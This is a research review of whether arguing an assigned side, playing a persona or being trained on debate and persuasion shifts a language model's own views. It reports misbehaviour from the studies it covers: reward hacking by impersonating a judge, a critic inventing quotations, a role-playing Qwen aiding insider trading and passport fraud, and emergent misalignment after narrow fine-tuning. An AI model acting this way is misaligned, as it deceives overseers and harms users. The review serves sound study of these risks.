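Armstrong looked at the residual stream to find out how the first answer affects the second. A language model processes text in layers, and the residual stream is the set of number lists it keeps as it does so, with one long list for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer uses these lists and adds to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

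Armstrong ran the model up to the word "Yes" after the sport question and recorded the list for that word, then did the same for "No". Subtracting one from the other gives the commitment direction for that question:

commitment direction = list after "Yes" − list after "No".

This calculation does not use the hobby question. Armstrong calculated that question's direction separately and measured how similar the two directions were. The more similar the directions, the more positive the coupling between the questions tended to be. In the 22 models, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was lower but did not disappear when Armstrong accounted for similar wording.

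Armstrong removed the direction to test whether it causes the coupling, which a correlation can't show. For each model, Armstrong averaged the commitment directions of many questions into one shared direction. Armstrong then reset the part of the residual stream along this direction to its usual level during processing, across a band of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even when Armstrong separated confident from uncertain answers. Removing a random direction from the tuned models typically left almost all of the coupling. This is strong evidence that the first answer influences the second mainly through one shared direction, regardless of the topic.

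However, "commitment" may be too specific a name for this direction. In a few models, removing it also changed answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer. Even with a gentler version of the procedure, only 66% of Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers to such questions stayed the same. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. The trace of an answer might therefore record little more than the fact that the model said yes, rather than a view about chess.

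### When "Yes" makes the next answer "No"

A model under pressure to be consistent should give compatible answers to related questions, but Armstrong's results often don't show this. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow instructions, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative couplings are reasonable, such as those between sport and hobby or fruit and vegetable. But five of the questions asked whether most members of a social group were honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and concerned with the public good. Answers to these should generally rise and fall together, and pairs of these questions make up about a sixth of all pairs. In one Qwen model, only 12% of all pairs had a positive coupling, so some of these related pairs must have lacked one.

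The first answer can have opposite effects on the second because the model stores a trace of the first answer in one step and uses it in another. The word "Yes" adds this trace, the commitment direction, to the residual stream. When the model processes the second question, attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, use the trace to make either "Yes" or "No" more likely. Training can reverse this effect without changing the trace.

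Armstrong tested this by adding a fixed amount of the "Yes" direction and recording how the second answer changed. The table gives the percentage of questions on which adding it made a "Yes" answer less likely.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later release | 0% | 96% |

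The two Qwen3-4B releases started from the same base model, so the gap between 14% and 96% must come from their post-training. Armstrong doesn't identify what in that training caused it. A preference for varied or balanced answers could explain the gap, but the evidence covers only three base models and can't confirm this.

The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, had a similar effect on the later Qwen release. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, and 12% of pairs had a positive coupling. When the prompt instead called the model a helpful assistant, about 81% did. The other five models that Armstrong tested this way changed much less. For at least one model, then, the role in the prompt determined whether earlier answers tended to attract later ones or repel them. An experiment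 on assigned advocacy that used only one system prompt could show leakage towards the assigned side in such a model, even though another prompt might produce the opposite result.

### "True" and "false" during a role

A commitment direction records which answer the model gave. Whether the model also comes to represent that answer as true is a separate question, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied it in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations whether the answer in the transcript was factual. They then measured the margin between true and false answers at different points in a conversation:

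margin = sum over the questions of (probe score for the true answer − probe score for the false answer).

A positive margin means that the model's activations still separate true from false in the usual way, and a negative one means that the probe now scores false answers as more factual than true ones.

When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the transcript included a few reversed answers, the margin turned negative even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples, so that it had to recognise a true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

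The improved probe still reversed during role-play. In one conversation the model gradually claims to be conscious. In another it explains the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed positive for general facts. The model's answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy in a fresh conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
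|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Accuracy on the consciousness questions depends on which answers the researchers consider true, and people disagree about some of those answers. The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its claims are easier to judge.

In another conversation, which comes closer to assigned advocacy, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, one for and one against. A language model wrote the conversation, and when the researchers replayed it through Gemma, the probe's output swung with the side Gemma was playing. At least according to this probe, then, a model can represent one side's claims as factual while arguing for them and reverse this a turn later. The experiment covers only the advocacy, because nobody told the model to stop and asked for its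 own view.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these reversals as the model playing a role, not as a deeper change in its knowledge or beliefs. The speed of the swings supports this interpretation, since beliefs that follow evidence should not reverse with every speaker. So does the finding that a script by a different model had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma had taken part in. But each new speech changed both the role and the most recent argument, so the model may partly have been following whatever it had just read. The probe also measured activations after an answer was in the transcript, which, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, can't establish that the representations cause the model's answers.

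The result makes internal evidence of leakage harder to use. If a probe indicated that a model represented "the charge is a good policy" as true after writing an essay in favour, the model's assessment might have changed, or it might still be answering in the assigned role. The probe could distinguish these only if researchers had already shown that its readings mean the same thing when the role changes, and Lampinen and colleagues found that even a probe designed for this purpose could fail.

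Dropping a role didn't fully restore the original readings. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its own earlier claims. The margin moved a long way back towards normal but stayed below zero.

### From one word to an essay

Gemma chose its own latitude answers, but the user chooses the side of an assigned essay. If self-consistency pressure depends on treating earlier answers as evidence, a model that keeps track of who picked the side should show almost none of it after assigned advocacy. Yet GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted toward the side of essays it had been ordered to write. Either the model failed to discount a position it hadn't chosen, or the essay's arguments caused most of the shift. The reading experiments make it likely that the arguments caused at least part of it.

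The effect sizes can't be carried from one study to another, because Kumaran and colleagues counted changes of mind between two options, Armstrong measured log-odds, and Lehr and colleagues used a seven-point scale, and there is no sound way to convert between these measures. A long essay may still have more influence than a short one, even though Temkit's result was flat from 5 to 50 verdicts. Each extra paragraph of an essay can add a new reason about the same question, whereas each extra verdict repeats the same kind of signal about a new item.

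It is uncertain whether an earlier answer pulls later ones towards it or pushes them away. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to its answer when it faced the same question again, but in most of Armstrong's tuned models, a "Yes" more often than not pushed the answer to a related question towards "No". Sincere assessment after an essay falls between these cases, because the user asks about the essay's own thesis but the model has never answered that question directly. GPT-4o moved towards the positions in its essays, which is closer to what Kumaran and colleagues found. No one has checked whether the commitment direction contributes to that shift. Armstrong's method could be used to test this in an open-weight model by removing the direction, asking for a sincere rating after essays on each side, and measuring how much leakage remains. Armstrong cautions that answers a model generates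 itself, or gives on a graded scale, may leave a different trace from the yes-or-no answers inserted in these tests.

The finding most likely to carry over to assigned advocacy is that a model's earlier answers influence it more when it is less certain. Gemma usually gave up a wrong answer about even numbers, and Temkit's models moved furthest on the items they were least sure of. A question such as whether a congestion charge is good policy is much more like those uncertain items than like arithmetic, so leakage should be larger on contested questions than on settled facts. Users also have the most reason to ask for an assessment on contested questions, and the least chance of noticing that it has shifted.

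It could also matter that the user openly asks for advocacy. Lampinen and colleagues tested two conversations in which a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the probe's readings. One about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the role-played conversations did. An assigned essay resembles these stories in that both sides know the user asked for a performance, but the model also makes claims about the real world in its own voice, as it does in the role-play. A direct comparison would present the same text of the case for the charge as a character's speech in a story, as an assigned essay or as the model's own opinion, and then ask for a sincere rating.

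## Does an advocate's persona outlast the instruction that set it up?

An instruction to argue one side can also give a model a character to play. A model asked to write as a campaigner for the congestion charge takes on a persona, which is a set of opinions, values and habits of speech that it keeps from one answer to the next. If it is still playing the campaigner when the user asks for its own view, it will praise the charge because a campaigner would, regardless of how strong the essay's arguments were.

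A persona can fade while its instruction still applies, or continue after the user has ended the exercise. Research on persona drift mostly measures fading. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, which the study attributed to the model's declining attention to the system prompt. The role prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) instructs models to stay in character even if the user directly asks them to stop, so a sincere answer would break the instruction.

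Leakage would come from a persona that lasts too long, so one that fades quickly should cause less of it. But experiments on fading keep the instruction in place and therefore don't show what happens when a user cancels it after a single essay.

### Measuring distance from the default assistant

Chat models also have a default persona, the helpful assistant that post-training teaches them to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from it. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. Another language model judged whether each response was in character.

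For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the responses that were in character. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across fully played roles.

To place a new response on the axis, they average its activations and project the result onto this direction, which gives a single number. A high number means the model is close to its default persona, and a low one means it is closer to a played character.

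Two checks support this reading. When Lu and colleagues looked for the main direction of variation among the roles alone, they found a similar axis in all three models, with the default assistant almost at one end. Changing the activations along the axis also changed how the models behaved. Qwen normally gave its own name when playing a debugger, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

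The axis measures how closely a model resembles the default assistant, not whether it agrees with an assigned side. Lawyers, consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, while a zealot is among the roles least like the default assistant in Gemma and Llama, and an advocate could resemble either. A model writing a measured policy brief for the charge might barely move along the axis, and campaigners for and against it could sit at the same point. A normal position on the axis therefore wouldn't rule out leakage.

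### Which requests move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

These averages suggest that a request for persuasive writing would cause little drift, but they cover many kinds of writing task. When Lu and colleagues grouped individual messages by the position of the next response, requests for a specific authorial voice were among those that led to drift, while bounded tasks and requests to edit a text kept the models near their default. A request for a speech by an angry shopkeeper would probably move the model further than a bounded request for 600 words in favour of the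 charge, because it also specifies a voice.

How quickly the model returns to the default assistant matters more for leakage. Lu and colleagues tried to predict each response's position from the content of the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position. If so, a question like "Setting the essay aside, is the charge a good policy?" should bring back the default assistant almost at once.

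However, this analysis doesn't separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones. In a therapy-like conversation, one emotional message tends to follow another, so the latest message could predict the model's position well even if that position carried over from turn to turn. A better test would change the request abruptly, as a user does when moving from requesting an essay to asking a sincere question.

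One of their case studies comes close. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for explanations raised it. After several turns, these requests had brought Qwen back to the assistant's usual range, although nobody had cancelled the role. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs and still complied in the other half.

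Lu and colleagues also tested 2,750 opening turns that combined a role with an unrelated question, each followed by harmful requests. The further the first response was from the default assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This might look like a persona carrying over, but nobody withdrew the role between the turns, so the original instruction could have influenced both answers. The models were also fairly small ones without reasoning training, and larger models may return at a different speed. (Lu and colleagues also tried limiting activations along the axis, which is a possible remedy for drift.)

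### When the persona's instruction disappears

A software fault removed a persona's instruction but kept the conversation it had shaped. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by treating Paul as someone else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced this to the agent's software, which had sent Paul's persona to the model at the start of the session but not on later turns. The earlier messages were still in the context window, but the system prompt no longer mentioned Paul.

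Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model. Each session included between 1 and 15 automated check-ins before a person wrote to the agent. In 20 sessions the persona stayed in the system prompt throughout, and none of them failed. In 40 sessions the software supplied it only on the first turn, and 37 failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as someone else or not recognising that the user was speaking to the agent. Follow-up tests varied the conversation and the way back to the persona:

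| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Persona missing after automated check-ins | 31 of 40 treated Paul as someone else |
| Persona missing after a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul | 0 of 20 did |
| Persona missing, and the greeting didn't use Paul's name | 0 of 10 did, but all 10 called themselves Claude when asked |
| User contradicted an agent that had failed | 13 of 37 resumed normal conversation as Paul |
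| Software restored the persona before the user's message | 20 of 20 answered normally |

Most of the agents that resumed normal conversation had not returned to the persona. When Fraile Navarro asked them whom the user was talking to, 1 of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. Fraile Navarro devised the scoring scheme behind these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. He calls the change latent identity reversion, because an agent can return to its default identity without visible sign in the conversation.

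The persona usually did not outlast its instruction, even when traces of it remained in the context window. This is encouraging about leakage, except that no agent treated Paul as someone else after the conversation rich in details about him. Fraile Navarro concludes that such a history can sustain a persona for a time, and an advocacy essay resembles that conversation more than it resembles an automated check-in. But the result for the 20 sessions counts only visible failures, so those agents may also have reverted silently, like the ten that behaved normally until someone asked who they were.

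Assigned advocacy differs from Paul's case because a user's request for an essay normally stays in the transcript. The instruction that set up Paul disappeared without anyone telling the agent to stop being him, and the remaining system prompt supported a different identity, Claude. Even if a model correctly says "I'm Claude", it could still rate the charge more highly because it had argued for it. The experiments cover one model and one type of agent software, so personas may be more or less persistent in other systems.

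### Partisans who are told to stop

The most direct test would be to have a model play a partisan or a devil's advocate, tell it to stop, and then ask for its own view. Running this test for both sides of an issue would measure leakage from the persona. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests whether an assigned political persona holds up when a user states an identity or opinion. Its system prompts give models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The models answer while the persona is in force, so the experiment doesn't test whether it outlasts the instruction. Cancelling the persona and repeating the questions would test that.

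Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, tested what happens when one persona replaces another. They told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, to show a high or low level of a personality trait. After one round of dialogue, they told it to show the opposite level, then gave it a personality questionnaire.

The new persona took effect, but more weakly than in a fresh conversation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 4.0 for openness with no persona and 1.0 when the only instruction was to be low in openness. When that instruction followed a highly open persona, the model scored 2.3. That is 1.7 points below the baseline, or 57% of the three-point drop the instruction caused on its own.

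Jia and colleagues attribute such results to the joint influence of both personas, but their results on a test of misleading images don't fit a simple blend. On one accuracy measure, the model scored 40.6 with no persona, 23.9 as an introvert and 14.1 as an extravert. A blend of the two personas should score between 14.1 and 23.9, but after switching from introvert to extravert the model scored 29.9, closer to the no-persona score than either persona alone. Switching may have weakened both personas without leaving the old one dominant. The old instruction also remained in the context window, and nobody had cancelled it, so the model had two conflicting instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a user asks the model to stop advocating.

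### Where long debates settle

A model that argues for 20 turns has more time to settle into a role than one that writes a single essay. Ko and Geiping studied this with models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Nemotron families. Two models debated one of 20 topics, such as tuition-free college, one assigned to support it and the other to oppose it. Each model's system prompt included the sentence "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint", which comes closer to assigning a persona than an ordinary essay request does.

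Ko and Geiping looked for attractor states, stable patterns of behaviour that conversations reach whatever their topic. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When two copies of the same model debated, their last responses fell into a region typical of that model. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to argue, so the pattern seems to come from the model rather than the advocacy.

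When two different models debated, their responses usually became more similar. On average, the distance between their last responses was 23.6% smaller than the distance between the responses each gave after debating a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least and led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku already tended to do. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest towards its partners.

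After each debate turn, every model rated six statements, such as "I support tuition-free public college", from 1 to 5. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever stance they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a topic became more supportive of it. Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. In the debates without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support. Grok was more supportive than Claude Haiku, which stayed below the midpoint.

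Softening could mean that the advocate's persona was fading, or that the opponent's arguments were persuading the model. The debates without sides offer a partial check, because a model whose persona fades should return to the level it reaches when it has no side. But those debates lack a committed opponent, so they can't distinguish the two causes when that level lies in the opponent's direction.

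Ko and Geiping also tried to separate the role from the model's judgement. Besides asking for its current stance, they asked how correct each statement was "based on the conversation so far". They expected the persona to influence answers to the second question less, but the two questions produced very similar results. The role may therefore have influenced the model's judgement as well as its performance. However, the second question's wording encouraged the model to judge from the debate, and the system prompt still specified what it believed, so neither question was a test of its sincere assessment.

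Style and stance can also change independently, as they did in Qian's debates, where Grok's responses on the two sides became more alike but its ratings still differed. In an example from *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers altered Gemma's activations to make it act more like a sceptic. Its reply to a user arguing as John Locke changed from flattery to respectful disagreement, but it still picked the same answer when it had to choose between two fixed options. An advocate's tone in a later answer is therefore poor evidence of leakage unless the model's assessment has changed too.

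### Telling a persona apart from leftover text

A lingering persona and the essay's arguments would both influence the later answer through the context window. The two explanations differ in whether the model continues the advocate's character or treats the arguments as reasons to believe the position.

A bias can survive its withdrawal without any persona. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a user repeatedly push a wrong answer to a factual question and then ask the model to ignore the pressure. The measure of what remained was

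residue = P(wrong answer after pressure and reset) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation).

On a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the residue was 0.66 for Mistral 7B, meaning the model gave the wrong answer 66 percentage points more probability than it would have in a clean conversation. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.27. Shnaidman's controls showed that neither the length of the conversation nor a mere mention of the wrong answer explained the effect. The models had not been given a role or a side to argue, so a tilt that remains after a request to start afresh doesn't show that a persona has survived.

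One way to isolate the persona is to assign the model a campaigner's role and cancel it before the model writes anything. If its sincere rating still depends on the side it was assigned, the essay can't be the cause, though the wording of the cancelled instruction could be. The reverse test keeps the essay but removes the description of the campaigner. *ANIMASK* (2026), which studies role-play in simulated stories, does something similar when it replaces a character's personality profile with "You are a character in this story" but keeps the character's name, location and memories of events.

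Questions on other topics would also help show whether the persona persists. Suppose a model plays a motorists' campaigner and writes that the charge would hurt small shops. If the persona persists, the model should also become more hostile to speed cameras, which the argument about shops gives it no reason to oppose. The test is imperfect because a model could infer the campaigner's general outlook from the essay alone. Repeating the test with the essay credited to a stranger would show how much of the change on other topics comes from reading the essay.

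In the information broker example, practical questions moved Qwen back towards its default persona, which suggests a further test. After the essay, a user could ask a few how-to questions about cooking before asking about the charge. The essay would still be in the context window, so leakage caused by its arguments should largely remain, while leakage caused by the persona should shrink. The extra text might also dilute the essay's influence. An experimenter could check this with a control task of equal length that keeps the model away from its default persona, such as writing a ghost's monologue. Measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis just before the rating would show whether the how-to questions had moved it back towards that default.

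After GPT-4o was told to write an essay friendly to Putin, its rating of his leadership moved only 19% of the way to the essay's view. This looks more like a small shift in nearly every conversation than a persona that persisted fully in about a fifth of them and disappeared in the rest. If the persona had persisted that way, individual ratings would have a standard deviation of about one point, or half a point after averaging four questions asked in separate branches. The results imply a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points in that average. The small shift could come from the essay's arguments or from a weak trace of the advocate's persona.

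## Does training a model to argue assigned sides change its default views?

Training changes a model's weights, so unlike an essay in the context window, it can affect every later conversation. If a developer trains a model on thousands of essays in favour of congestion charges, the model could give a different opinion of the charges even to users who have never asked it for an essay.

The usual baseline can't reveal this, because it comes from a fresh conversation with the same model. If training has raised the model's rating of the charge from 40 to 55, the baseline will be 55 too. An experimenter instead needs two copies of one model. One copy trains on essays for the charge and the other on essays against it, and both then rate the charge in fresh conversations:

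training leakage = mean(y | trained on "for") − mean(y | trained on "against").

### What balanced training can and can't prevent

Training a model to argue assigned sides could make it favour one side, make it less accurate or less well calibrated in general, or make it a more persuasive writer without changing its views. These effects can occur together but need different tests. Ratings of the charge would show a shift towards one side, questions with known answers would show a loss of accuracy, and readers' reactions would show greater persuasiveness.

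Training on equal numbers of essays for and against the charge should prevent a shift towards one side, because the two sets push the model in opposite directions, but it won't cancel habits that both sets share. If the essays on both sides leave out the best objection and overstate their evidence, the model gets twice as much practice at both habits.

Balance can even make a model less accurate. Suppose the essays come with no instruction naming a side, and let q be the probability that the model argues for the charge. Training lowers the average loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the training text. The part of the loss that depends on the side is

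−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = ½. A model that begins at 30% should therefore drift towards 50%. That might be tolerable for a contested policy, but on a settled question it would move a correct answer towards a coin toss.

An average of 50% could also hide very one-sided answers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth in the charge's first year, and the model correctly says 40% before training. Afterwards it says 70% in half of its conversations and 10% in the other half. The average is still 40%, so a comparison of averages would find no change. But the expected squared error of a forecast is

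(stated probability − true probability)² + true probability × (1 − true probability),

which has risen from 0.24 to 0.33. Each user now gets a worse forecast.

Training can also reward one side more than the other even when both sides give the same number of speeches. In Carro and colleagues' prompted debates, the judge usually picked the same side of a question, whichever model defended it. If a judge prefers the case for the charge in 80 of 100 debates, and the developer trains only on winning speeches, the model will learn from 80 speeches for the charge and 20 against.

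### Training models to win debates

Debate training is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Ideally, the debaters help the judge by pointing out errors in each other's cases. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a version of Llama 3 8B to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one debater defending the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages they quoted.

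Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on both sides of each of 1,252 questions. They scored each speech by how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Training then compared two speeches for the same side of the same question and taught the model to prefer the first with probability

σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, γ is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the judge likes one answer and adds the same bonus to every speech defending it, the bonus cancels in r₁ − r₂. This design therefore avoids most of the imbalance that comes from training only on winners.

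For comparison, another version of the model was trained as a consultant, which argues its assigned side without an opponent. The assigned side was correct half the time. An ordinary request for a one-sided essay is closer to consultancy than to debate.

| Change during training | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 31% to 67% | 36% to 50% |
| Words quoted from the story | up 96% | down 70% |
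| Judge's accuracy | up 4 points | no clear change |

(The two win rates aren't directly comparable, because debaters faced other versions of the model while consultants only had to convince the judge. The fall in quotation was barely statistically significant.)

The consultants also became repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. To test whether the models had learned to argue well or only to persuade one particular judge, Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the speeches. The correlation between win rates under GPT-4o and under the original judge was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. Training with an opponent therefore seems to affect what a model learns, even when the assigned sides are balanced.

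None of these measurements tests how the trained model would answer if someone simply asked it the question. A lasting shift in opinion seems unlikely, since each question concerns the plot of a particular story, and defending a wrong answer about one story gives the model no reason to believe anything about the next. But half of the speeches defended an answer that the story didn't support, so the model could carry a general readiness to defend wrong answers into other uses.

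### A model that learns to solve and to criticise

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems with final answers that are easy to check. The model learned two roles with one set of weights. As the solver, it chose and defended its own answer, and as the critic, it responded to the solver's answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

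The critic always argued the same side, because its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. When the solver's accuracy peaked at about 75%, the critic had to argue against a correct answer in roughly three cases out of four to earn its reward.

A comparison model trained as a solver with no critic. It learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy was higher at its peak and then held up:

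| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Solver rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

These figures are the closest that either debate-training study comes to measuring the trained model's own answers. The solver had no assigned answer to defend, and it got better at maths despite practising one-sided criticism. Any harm from that practice was evidently smaller than the benefit of a judge that was harder to fool. However, the solver was still trained to persuade a judge, so its answers weren't sincere assessments. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the two roles may interfere because they share weights, and the experiment can't show how well the solver would have done without that interference.

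The critic's behaviour shows that an instruction can have little effect when the reward contradicts it. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to flaws that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over the wording of the problems. A critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

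Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give incorrect answers. It did so at first, but the reward led it to ignore the instruction during training and solve the problems properly. A developer therefore can't tell what a model has learned from reinforcement learning by reading the role described in its prompt.

If the habit of finding fault carries over to ordinary use, the model might raise needless objections when a user asks it to check a correct calculation. Its sincere answers would then be less well calibrated, even if its opinions on particular subjects hadn't changed. Kenton and colleagues measured rewards, the judge's performance and accuracy in maths, none of which would reveal this problem. They also warn that sound reasoning may be harder to distinguish from merely plausible arguments on subjective questions, which have no answer key.

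### Persuasion training and false claims

Persuasion research covers the political questions that debate training has mostly left out. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 UK participants. In the main conditions, a model talked to each participant and tried to persuade them of a stance the researchers had chosen. This is assigned advocacy, but the study measured only the participants' opinions before and after it, not the models'. The researchers also used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a sample of those ratings against professional fact-checkers.

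Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The details of the study don't support the conclusion that persuasion training damages a model's knowledge. The researchers used two methods on Llama models. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which changed its weights. In the other method, the model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness, which left the first model's weights unchanged.

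| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims | Changed the speaking model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.3 points | +4.9 points | Yes |
| Choosing among replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points | No |

The fine-tuned models became more accurate, and their small gain in persuasion could easily be due to chance. Many of the available conversations came from GPT-4o, so weaker models may have become more accurate by learning from its better-informed answers. The loss of accuracy came from choosing among replies the model could already write.

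The difference between two versions of GPT-4o is more worrying. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the post-training, so the weights presumably differed. But the researchers couldn't see the details of that training, and nothing suggests that it involved arguing assigned sides.

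This drop is in accuracy while persuading, not in accuracy when a user asks a sincere question. Prompts alone can lower accuracy during persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the same study, a large Llama model made somewhat more false claims when told to use fabricated information. A model can follow such instructions without any change in what it would say once the persuasion is over. To measure whether training changes those later answers, researchers would have to ask each model plain questions about the disputed claims in a fresh conversation, before and after training.

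The same test would show whether fine-tuning had shifted the models' political views. Hackenburg and colleagues designed their issues to balance liberal and conservative positions, but then trained the models on the conversations that changed people's minds the most. If participants were easier to persuade in one direction, the training set could have leaned that way despite the balanced issues.

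### Conspiracy pages presented as honest opinion

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a model on deliberately one-sided material. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that others had altered to make it less likely to refuse requests. They trained it first on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, then on persuasive arguments about a range of claims, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, labelled to show which had changed people's minds more.

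They tested the result on 835 US participants, who read arguments about ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each one:

| What participants read | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Argument by the model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Argument by the model after persuasion training | 0.178 |
| Argument by the model after training on pairs | 0.185 |
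| Argument by GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasion training clearly made the model's arguments more effective than conspiracy training alone had, but the final stage added no detectable benefit. GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which conflicts with earlier research. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister the study. The effects may therefore differ in size in other settings.

They suggest that persuasiveness can be trained and is independent of a model's ideological biases. Their experiment can't establish this, because it measured the readers' attitudes and not the model's. It also didn't include a model given persuasion training without conspiracy training.

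The conspiracy stage did change the model's behaviour beyond the topic of conspiracies. Before this stage, the model still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive. Afterwards it complied, although the conspiracy pages contained no such requests. Dalmiere and colleagues wanted this side effect because they couldn't have run the later stages without it.

The prompt used with the conspiracy pages could also have affected what the model learned. Its instructions were to write an opinion of the user's text and to be "helpful, truthful and honest", so the training presented conspiracy theories as the model's sincere view. A developer who wanted to keep the material separate from the model's own opinions would instead have prompted it to imitate a conspiracy theorist.

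### How narrow training spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama 3.3 70B after training on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

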